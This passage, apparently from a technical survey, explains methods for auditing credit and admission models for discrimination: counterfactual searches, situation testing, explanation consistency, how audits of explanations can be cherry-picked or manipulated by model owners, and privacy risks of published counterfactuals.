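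The test can also miss a real effect, because CERTIFAI counts a change of race or gender as part of the distance. With the two income thresholds above, applicant b needs 7 more in income as a member of group B and 5 more as a member of group A. If changing group adds 3 to the distance, the counterfactual in group A is at distance 8, while the one in group B is at distance 7. The search will therefore leave the group unchanged, and the test will not detect the effect. Leaving the attribute out of the distance avoids this problem.

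None of these tests can find anything if the model doesn't take the attribute as an input. Switching sex then changes no decisions, so there are no pairs to find, and the two CERTIFAI runs differ only by chance. A model that penalised women through their working hours would pass. The auditor has to compare real people from the two groups instead, or decide which other features should change along with the group.

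### Comparing the nearest people in each group

In its original legal form, situation testing compares pairs of people who are similar except for a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, turned it into a nearest-neighbour search of past decisions:

1. Take a complainant from the protected group.
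2. Find the k closest records in the complainant's own group and the k closest in the other group, using only the permitted features to measure distance.
3. Calculate the share of each set that the model rejected.
4. Subtract the other group's share from the own group's share, and flag the case if the difference is above a chosen limit, often zero.

This search needs both accepted and rejected records in the pool, unlike the search for counterfactual explanations. Luong and colleagues also used the flags to prevent discrimination by changing the decisions in flagged records before training a new classifier on them.

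Suppose the model rejected 7 of the 10 women nearest to a complainant and 4 of the 10 nearest men. The difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two shares, the usual one-sided 95% interval starts at:

lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k)

With k = 10, the lower limit is −0.05, so chance could explain the difference. With k = 30 and the same shares, the lower limit is 0.10, and the difference is statistically significant. But the 30 nearest people resemble the complainant less than the 10 nearest do. If k covers everyone, the difference becomes the gap in rejection rates between the groups.

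Because the neighbours are real people, a difference reflects decisions that the model or lender actually made, but it doesn't show why those decisions differed. If a loan officer made them, the men may have had merits that the file doesn't record. If a model made them, the auditor can include all of its inputs in the distance, but the matches will still be imperfect.

An experiment with artificial data shows how much imperfect matches can matter. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023) uses 5,000 generated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Its model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance exceeds $225,000. The model doesn't receive gender, so a man and a woman with the same salary and bank balance always get the same decision. Situation testing with k = 15 still flagged 55 women for possible discrimination.

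The longer version of the paper, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), gives the average finances of the neighbours in those 55 cases. The women had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which come to about $224,800 under the model's formula. The men's averages come to about $227,900. This puts the average woman just below the threshold and the average man just above it. Since the model gives men and women with the same finances the same decision, financial differences like this must explain all 55 flags.

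Some flags can also arise because the audit runs so many tests. Testing 1,712 women at the 5% level could produce as many as 86 significant results by chance, and situation testing found only 44. The interval is also unreliable when a group's decisions are unanimous. For one woman in the experiment, the model rejected all 16 people in one set and accepted all 16 in the other. The formula gives an interval from 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that a sample of 32 people leaves no uncertainty.

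As with any nearest-neighbour search, the result also depends on how distance is measured. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes this as a drawback of such tests and cites an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns each feature's weight from data.

Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, divide each numerical feature into ranges instead of using a distance. They compare each person with members of the other group who have the same ranges and categories. They add features one at a time, and a person who runs out of matches keeps the score from the last step that had matches. The final score is an average over many random orders of the features.

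To test this, they changed some non-white people's outcomes in the Adult data from favourable to unfavourable, and some white people's from unfavourable to favourable. Their score detected the added discrimination, and they judged the nearest-neighbour score (k = 32) less sensitive.

Their score varies more partly because it is the person's own outcome (1 or 0) minus the share of favourable outcomes among the matches. If 30% of people with a certain profile succeed regardless of race, everyone with that profile who fails scores −0.3 and everyone who succeeds scores 0.7. The average is correctly zero, but a score of −0.3 is not evidence that the person suffered discrimination.

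### Adjusting the comparison for effects of the attribute

Situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this ignores any effect of gender on salary, a criticism they take from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. They argue that if women have to work harder than men to reach a given salary, the fair comparison is with men who earn more.

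Counterfactual situation testing first uses a causal model to estimate what the complainant's features would have been in the other group. For one woman in the artificial data, the adjusted profile raises her salary from $35,000 to $50,796 and also increases her bank balance. The search then finds the k women nearest to her real profile and the k men nearest to the adjusted one. The difference score is calculated the same way as before.

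The original loan model requires an income of 50 from everyone. If a causal model estimates that belonging to group B lowers income by 6 and has no effect on tenure, applicant b, at (45, 2), has an adjusted profile of (51, 2). Plain situation testing compares b's neighbours with members of group A who earn about 45. The loan model rejects both sets, so the difference is 0. The counterfactual version compares the same neighbours with members of group A who earn about 51. The loan model accepts those members, so the difference is 1.

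The table shows how many people each version flagged. The law school experiments use records of 21,790 real applicants, but Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the admission rule themselves, and it accepts only 2.3% of them.

| Data and protected group | Plain, k = 15 | Counterfactual, k = 15 | Plain, k = 250 | Counterfactual, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial loans, women | 55 | 288 | 204 | 534 |
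| Law school, non-white applicants | 33 | 256 | 78 | 503 |
| Law school, women | 77 | 78 | 484 | 493 |

The two versions flagged almost the same number of women applying to law school, presumably because the causal model gives gender only a small effect on grades and test scores. With k = 15, the plain version even found more statistically significant cases, 57 versus 43.

Finding more cases does not make the counterfactual version more accurate. In the artificial loan data, Alvarez and Ruggieri lowered women's salaries and balances themselves, so they know the adjustment is right. The adjustment reduces the women's rejection rate from 60.9% to 38.7%, close to the men's 39.2%. With real data, nobody knows the protected attribute's true effect. If group B's income were lower by 4 instead of 6, applicant b's adjusted income would be 49, the model would reject people with that income, and the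 case would disappear.

Even with the right causal model, a flag combines two findings, that the attribute affected the person's finances and that the model's decisions depend on those finances. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that looking for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased can seem like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They treat a flag as initial evidence, which the lender can answer by showing a business need for the features it uses.

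Some flagged people received the decision they wanted. In one version of their method, Alvarez and Ruggieri count the complainant and her adjusted profile among the neighbours. With k = 15, this version flagged 420 women in the loan data. The model rejected 376 of them but would have accepted their adjusted profiles, so for these women it fails Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. The other 44 would have received the same decision either way. Their neighbours' average finances suggest that the model accepted most of them, although it rejected some similar women. An audit of complaints should count these cases separately.

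The method can also test combinations of attributes. In the law school data, Alvarez and Ruggieri found 8 non-white women who were flagged both as women and as non-white applicants, with k = 15. When they treated non-white women as a single group and compared them with everyone else, they found 130.

Race appears to explain most of the additional cases. In the test for race, the rule rejected on average 93% of the nearest non-white applicants and 23% of the white applicants in the comparison. In the test for gender, it rejected 96% of the women and 94% of the men. An audit that required separate evidence for each attribute would therefore miss most of these cases.

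### Matching on merit and comparing explanations

Popoola and Sheppard test whether the same features drive a model's predictions for comparable people in different groups. They match each person with the nearest real person in the other group who has the same true outcome, such as having repaid a loan. They compute distance using only features they consider legitimate measures of merit, such as income and debt.

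They then use integrated gradients to calculate how much each feature contributes to each person's score. This method starts from an average profile, moves in a straight line to the person's profile and adds up the model's response to each feature along the way. Both people in a pair have the same starting profile. After scaling the two lists of contributions to length 1, Popoola and Sheppard define:

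inconsistency = (distance between the two lists) / 2

The result is 0 if the contributions are in the same proportions and 1 if they are exactly opposite. The table gives the averages for an ordinary neural network, a model trained with reductions (a method that constrains differences in error rates between groups), and a network trained to reduce the inconsistency.

| Data | Ordinary network | Reductions | Trained for consistency |
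|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Artificial | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

(For mortgages, the paper's text gives the last figure as 0.26.) On Adult, reductions cut the gap in error rates from 12 points to 5 but increased the inconsistency. Under the ordinary network, about 68% of people in German Credit had the same prediction as their match but a different explanation. Popoola and Sheppard call this hidden bias and consider it disparate treatment under US credit law.

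The inconsistency score can't establish whether the protected attribute itself changes the decision, because two people can have different explanations under the same rule. Suppose a model adds income and tenure, and the average profile is (50, 5). Two applicants from different groups both earn 52, and the auditor matches them on income alone. If their tenures are 3 and 7, their contributions are (2, −2) and (2, 2), and the inconsistency is 0.71. The model applied the same rule to both applicants, and the inconsistency comes from their difference in tenure, which the auditor didn't match on.

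Popoola and Sheppard recognise that differences between matched people can raise the score, and expect closer matches to limit the effect. But a close match on financial features doesn't limit differences in other features. Matching people within the same group as well would be a useful check. If two women with similar finances had explanations as different as those of a woman and a man, the inconsistency would have little to do with sex.

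Choosing merit features also requires judgement. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard include age, which is a protected attribute in US lending. Matching on the true outcome, like measuring social burden, requires repayment data that lenders lack for rejected applicants.

### Generating a version of the person in the other group

Genetic search can replace the matched person with an invented one. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Fairness* (Dandl, Pfisterer and Bischl, 2022) proposes a genetic search that audits a model for counterfactual fairness without a causal model. It optimises several objectives, as MOC does for ordinary counterfactual explanations. Auditors don't have to agree on a causal graph, but the search has no direct information about which features the protected attribute affects.

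*Multi-Objective Counterfactuals for Counterfactual Fairness in User-Centered AI* (Amin, 2023) gives an example of a closely related method adapted from MOC. A random forest predicted with 90% probability that a Black law student would not do well in the first year. The search generated 230 alternative profiles, and a second model classified 44 of them as white with high probability. The random forest gave 39 of those 44 a better chance of doing well than it gave the student.

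This suggests a racial disparity, but confirming it requires a comparison with the other 186 profiles. If the random forest also gave about 89% of them a better chance, the improvement would come from how the search generates profiles, not from race.

Amin also proposes a score for each person, based on the average difference between the model's prediction for that person and its predictions for the generated profiles, and interprets any value above zero as a sign of unfairness. But the generated profiles also differ from the person in features such as test scores, so even a model that applies the same rule to everyone will usually produce scores above zero.

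The result also depends on the rule the second model has learned for assigning people to groups. If it assigns anyone with more than five years' tenure to group A, the closest version of applicant b in that group, counting tenure in whole years, is (45, 6). The loan model still rejects that profile, so the audit finds no problem. If the second model instead assigns anyone with an income of at least 50 to group A, the closest version is (50, 2). The loan model accepts that profile, so the audit reports that changing b's group would change the decision.

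## How should an auditor choose, combine and report the searches?

Genetic search suits an auditor who wants to learn about the model's rule, while nearest-neighbour search suits one who wants to know how far rejected people are from real accepted ones.

| Question | Search | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave where real people are? | Nearest-neighbour search, and genetic search limited to well-populated regions | Burden from each search, and how far the invented profiles are from real records |
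| How does the model behave anywhere? | Genetic search with wide feature ranges | Burden, and any accepted regions without real people |
| What could a rejected person do? | Either search, limited to feasible changes | Burden, and the share of each group with no feasible counterfactual |
| Did the model treat similar people differently? | Situation testing, or switching the protected attribute if the model receives it | Differences in decisions between matched people |

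An ordinary counterfactual search can't answer the last question. For the other three, an auditor should run both searches if possible, since each can reveal errors in the other.

### Settings to fix before the audit

An auditor who tries enough distances, pools and seeds will probably find one combination that shows a gap and another that doesn't. In the loan example, changing the units of income was enough to move a flip-rate gap from 0 to 100 points. The auditor should therefore write down these settings before running either search:

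- the distance, including how it scales each feature
- the frozen features and the permitted range of every other feature
- the reference pool, which should normally contain held-out records that the model accepts, without duplicates
- the number of counterfactuals per person, k: one for burden, and at least 20 for flip rates, since Cornacchia and colleagues found that most gaps were stable from about that number
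- the random seeds for genetic search, and the number of profiles it may test per person

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) recommends declaring seeds in advance and limiting searches by the number of model evaluations rather than by running time, which depends on the hardware.

Their experiments show that selective reporting is hard to detect afterwards. They used DiCE's random method with ten seeds to explain a random forest's predictions on Adult. An imaginary provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes for each person, but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who saw the results from all ten seeds would have found nothing wrong among the first ten people, and only eight cases among the first 100 where the provider had passed over a counterfactual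 with fewer changes.

Average quality scores were even less revealing. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the restriction made its explanations look better. An auditor who reruns a provider's code can confirm that it produces the reported results, but cannot tell how many other runs the provider discarded.

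### Who should choose the search?

The auditor should choose the search, because a model's owner has an interest in the result. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, explain that an owner can influence explanations by altering the model or its data, or by leaving the model alone and exploiting the choices available when generating explanations. An owner who picks the search, the distance or the pool after seeing several results is exploiting those choices.

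In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks so that a particular search would report similar average distances for two groups, even though much closer counterfactuals existed for the advantaged group. The search found these only after a small, fixed change to the person's profile.

One of their datasets describes US communities, and the favourable prediction is a low risk of violent crime. Using the search method of Wachter and colleagues, an auditor would have measured average distances of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. The small change reduced the distance for the others to 1.8. The manipulated model was 80.9% accurate, and an ordinary one was 81.2% accurate. On German Credit, the change only roughly halved the distances.

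The manipulation works because a search that improves one profile step by step can get stuck far from the closest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues tested four gradient-based searches of this kind, but not genetic or nearest-neighbour search. A genetic search that starts from many scattered profiles is probably harder to manipulate, and nearest-neighbour search doesn't improve a profile step by step. But an owner who supplies the reference pool could leave out inconvenient records, so the auditor should draw the pool from the lender's full files.

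Adding random noise to the starting profile was the most effective defence tested. On the crime data, it reduced the hidden advantage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.2, although the manipulated model trained against this search was less accurate, at 75.3%. Searching over fewer features and requiring smaller models also helped.

Keeping the search secret would make it harder for a lender to train a model against it. However, Slack and colleagues point out that regulators often publish their tests so that companies know what the rules require. An auditor can publish the method early and still keep part of the search unpredictable by drawing the random seeds only after the lender has submitted its model.

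### The audit step by step

Once the settings are fixed, the audit can proceed as follows:

1. Run both searches on the same rejected people, with the same distance and restrictions.
2. Repeat the genetic search with every seed, and keep each person's closest counterfactual. Extra runs can only bring the result closer to the true boundary distance. If a group's burden is still falling after the last few seeds, the search needs more evaluations.
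3. Compare the two distances for each person. If the nearest record is closer than the invented profile, and the genetic search was allowed to build that record, the genetic search has failed for that person. Report how often this happens in each group, and use the shorter distance.
4. Bootstrap the pool: draw a new pool of the same size at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and run the nearest-neighbour search again. Several hundred repetitions show whether the gap depends on a few records. Resample the rejected people too, since they are also a sample.
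5. Count the people in each group for whom a search found no counterfactual, or fewer than k.
6. Report each group's average, the gap and the ratio.
7. Compare the flip rates with those that random draws from the accepted people would give.

Each bootstrap pool leaves out about 37% of the original records, so the nearest neighbours are further away. The auditor should therefore use the bootstrap to judge how much the gap varies, and estimate the size of the gap from the full pool.

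An average leaves out people for whom the search failed, but a median can include them if the auditor treats their distances as longer than everyone else's. If a search fails for 30% of rejected women and 5% of rejected men, the averages cover only 70% of the women and 95% of the men.

### What to do when the searches disagree

This example uses invented numbers. A lender's model has rejected 400 women and 600 men. It does not receive sex, and 80% of the 3,000 accepted records in the pool belong to men. The audit gives these results:

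| Measure | Women | Men | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden, genetic search | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Burden, nearest-neighbour search | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Average distance from invented profile to nearest accepted record | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Flip rate, genetic search | 22% | 18% | 4 points | 1.2 |
| Flip rate, nearest-neighbour search | 78% | 21% | 57 points | 3.7 |

If only nearest-neighbour search finds a large gap in burden, the two groups may be equally far from the model's decision boundary, with fewer accepted records near the part of the boundary closest to the women.

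The auditor can test this by thinning the data only for the men's searches. Deleting men's records from the shared pool would also increase the women's distances, because most of the women's neighbours are men. The auditor therefore searches the whole pool for rejected women but only a random part of it for rejected men, and shrinks that part until the men's invented profiles are also, on average, 2.6 from the nearest accepted record in it. If the men's nearest-neighbour burden is then 4.0, the gap has fallen from 1.2 to 0.2, so sparse data explain most of the original gap.

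Thinning becomes difficult when there are many features. With six, the formula of Bhattacharyya and colleagues implies that the auditor would have to cut the 3,000 records to only 47 to double the typical distance to a record, so the auditor should average over many random selections. If the gap had remained near 1.2, the auditor would next check whether the women's invented profiles lay in an empty region that hid a real disadvantage.

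The flip rates add little here. Random draws from a pool that is 80% male would give a gap of 60 points, close to the 57 that nearest-neighbour search found. The 4-point gap from genetic search has a standard error of up to 2.6 points, so chance could explain it.

Suppose the lender retrains its model, and only genetic search finds a gap. Genetic search gives burdens of 3.0 for women and 1.5 for men, while nearest-neighbour search gives 4.2 and 4.1. The auditor should check whether the profiles invented by genetic search are near real accepted records. One reasonable limit for "near" is the distance within which 95% of accepted records have another accepted record.

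Suppose 5% of the women's profiles and 45% of the men's are beyond this limit, and most of those men's profiles have a loan term of one month, which nobody on file has requested. The auditor runs the genetic search again without such profiles, and the burdens become 3.1 and 2.9. The gap came almost entirely from a flaw in the model in a region with no real records, which men could reach more easily. The auditor should report the flaw separately, because it is weak evidence of how the model treats current applicants. If the men's profiles had been close to real records, the gap would more likely have reflected how the model treats those applicants. Nearest-neighbour search could have missed that gap because the nearest records lay too far beyond the boundary.

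If both searches find a gap in the same direction, the auditor should check whether the genetic search started from the records that the nearest-neighbour search retrieved, as DiCE's genetic search does by default. If it did, a second run from random profiles provides more independent evidence. If neither search finds a gap, the result applies only to the averages, because large differences between individuals can cancel out.

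### Searches that combine both approaches

A genetic search with a density limit suits an audit of how the model treats its current applicants. It can still find profiles just across the decision boundary, but not in regions without data. The auditor should set the limit in advance and report how many people in each group have no counterfactual that meets it.

Retrieval followed by edits is more useful for explaining a flip-rate gap. NICE stops copying values once the model accepts the profile, so it tends to leave out features that the model doesn't use. In the invented case, if NICE reduced the flip-rate gap from 57 points to 6, the auditor could conclude that most flips came from features the applicants did not need to change.

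The edits make profiles less typical. Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, measured the average distance from counterfactuals to their five nearest training records in German Credit. It was 2.64 for unedited records and between 3.54 and 3.81 for NICE's three edited versions, including the one designed for plausibility.

Group-level audits look for changes that would help many people at once, which is useful when a regulator wants to know what barrier a group faces. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two such methods. GLOBE-CE finds a direction of change that applies to a whole group, such as higher income and fewer debts, and FACTS compares subgroups that share common combinations of feature values.

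FACTS tests several definitions of fairness. Under equal effectiveness, the same share of each group can gain approval through the available changes. Under equal choice of recourse, each group has a similar number of changes that work. A model could meet the first definition but fail the second if women had one change that worked and men had five.

### What FACEGroup measures and finds

For FACEGroup, which selects a few accepted records to serve a whole group, Fragkathoulas and colleagues measure fairness through three quantities: the number of records selected, the largest cost allowed, and coverage, which is the share of the group that can reach a selected record. Their main measures are:

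- k₀, the smallest number of records that covers everyone
- d₀, the smallest cost limit that covers everyone
- kAUC, the coverage that a fixed number of records achieves, averaged over a range of cost limits
- dAUC, the coverage within a fixed cost limit, averaged over different numbers of records
- cAUC, the cost of reaching a fixed level of coverage, averaged over different numbers of records

kAUC, dAUC and cAUC are scaled so that auditors can compare groups. Higher is better for kAUC and dAUC, and lower is better for cAUC. The reported saturation points are those beyond which a higher cost limit or more records bring no improvement.

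Averaging over a range of settings keeps the conclusion from depending on one arbitrary choice. Suppose one record covers 60% of both groups at the highest cost limit, but group A reaches 60% at a much lower limit. The final coverage is equal, but kAUC is higher for group A.

On Adult, with an XGBoost model, they found the following:

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed to cover everyone (k₀) | 9 | 12 |
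| Cost limit needed to cover everyone (d₀) | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Highest coverage with one record | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| Highest coverage with five records | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| kAUC with one record | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| kAUC with 13 records | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| cAUC for full coverage | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Men do slightly better when there are few records, but women do better when the audit requires full coverage. Fragkathoulas and colleagues interpret the second result as a systemic disadvantage for men. This is surprising for Adult, where most of the audits by Cornacchia and colleagues suggested a disadvantage for women.

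Full coverage depends on the people who are hardest to reach, and there may be very few of them. With a cost limit of 0.8, 12 records already cover 99.3% of men. The number of records also depends on how many disconnected subgroups a group contains, because each subgroup needs at least one record. Men have five subgroups and women three, and the two smallest male subgroups account for two of the 12 records. The cost figures are also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the minimum cost of full coverage as 0.55 for women and 1.40 for men, rather than 0.93 and 1.04.

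The audit also includes only people with at least one feasible counterfactual. People without one may be worse off than everyone in the audit, so an auditor using FACEGroup should report the share of each group that has no feasible counterfactual.

Subgroup results can reveal differences that group averages hide. Fragkathoulas and colleagues report that Black women and Black men have the highest costs within their groups. However, race cannot change in the graph, so white people, who make up about 85% of the Adult dataset, should form their own subgroup. The paper names no white subgroup and describes the highest-cost subgroups as also the largest, so the labels may be wrong. These results need checking before anyone relies on them.

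The most useful result for finding proxies is how often each feature changes. Counterfactuals for both groups often raised age. Women's frequently changed relationship status, while men's rarely did and relied more on changes to education and occupation. An auditor could then test the effect of relationship status alone.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues also compared FACEGroup with GLOBE-CE and AReS, which describes group-level changes as rules. On Adult, 100% of FACEGroup's counterfactuals were feasible, compared with 16% for AReS and less than 1% for GLOBE-CE. FACEGroup's perfect score was guaranteed because it chooses only from records that are reachable in its own graph, and the test used that graph to define feasibility.

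### Access and running time

Nearest-neighbour search needs complete records, while a basic genetic search needs only feature ranges and access to the model. The table shows how long an outside auditor would need to search for counterfactuals for 1,000 people in the Adult dataset if the lender's system answered 100 queries per second.

| | Nearest-neighbour search | Genetic search (GeCo) |
|---|---|---|
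| Model evaluations | 45,222 | About 15 million |
| Time for one run | 8 minutes | 42 hours |
| Cost of repeating | Bootstrapping the pool needs no new evaluations | Ten seeds take over 17 days |

The nearest-neighbour figures assume that the auditor stores the model's decisions. If network access is slow, the auditor could run nearest-neighbour search for everyone and genetic search for a random sample from each group. With direct access to the model, ten runs of GeCo would take under an hour.

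### Privacy

Nearest-neighbour search can expose the people whose records it returns. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. In her thesis, Goethals gives the example of Lisa, a rejected applicant whose explanation refers to a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If Lisa knows from public information that only Fiona fits that age, sex and city, she learns Fiona's salary.

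The risk that an attacker could identify someone varies between datasets. Goethals found that features an attacker might know, such as age and marital status, uniquely identified 3% of people in Adult and 84% in German Credit. These shares depend on which features the attacker knows, and German Credit had more such features.

One solution is to blur those features until at least ten people fit the description, for example by replacing an age of 24 with a range of 24 to 27. By a standard measure, this lost 0.6% of the information in counterfactuals for the Adult dataset and 21% for German Credit. The model may reject some profiles within the blurred ranges, but it accepted at least 85% of those tested in each of six datasets. Blurring can also make one group's explanations vaguer than another's. In five of the six datasets, minority groups' counterfactuals lost more information because fewer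 people shared their characteristics.

Blurring does not remove all risk, because the counterfactual still contains the exact salary. If an attacker knows that everyone who fits the description earns about the same, the blurred ranges offer little protection.

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual:

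| Method | Adult | COMPAS | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE's nearest-neighbour method | 1.22 | 3.45 | 0.81 |
| NICE | 0.76 | 3.02 | 0.00 |
| DiCE's gradient-based method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The value of 0.81 for HELOC means at least 19% of the supposedly retrieved records matched nobody. DiCE edits numerical features by default, which would explain the mismatches, since HELOC is mostly numerical. NICE's edits prevented nearly all exact matches on HELOC but gave little protection on COMPAS, which has only eight features and many identical records.

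They also tested whether an attacker with a set of counterfactuals but no access to the model could tell who was in the training data. For DiCE's nearest-neighbour method, the attack's AUC was 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.51 on Adult, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The Adult result is reassuring for the average person in the training data, but not for someone whose complete record appears in an explanation.

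Babaei and colleagues did not test genetic search, which may also return real records, especially with DiCE's default starting population. An auditor should check invented profiles for exact matches with real records before publishing them. The safest arrangement is to run both searches on the lender's own systems, publish only group results, and leave out groups so small that an average could reveal one person's data.
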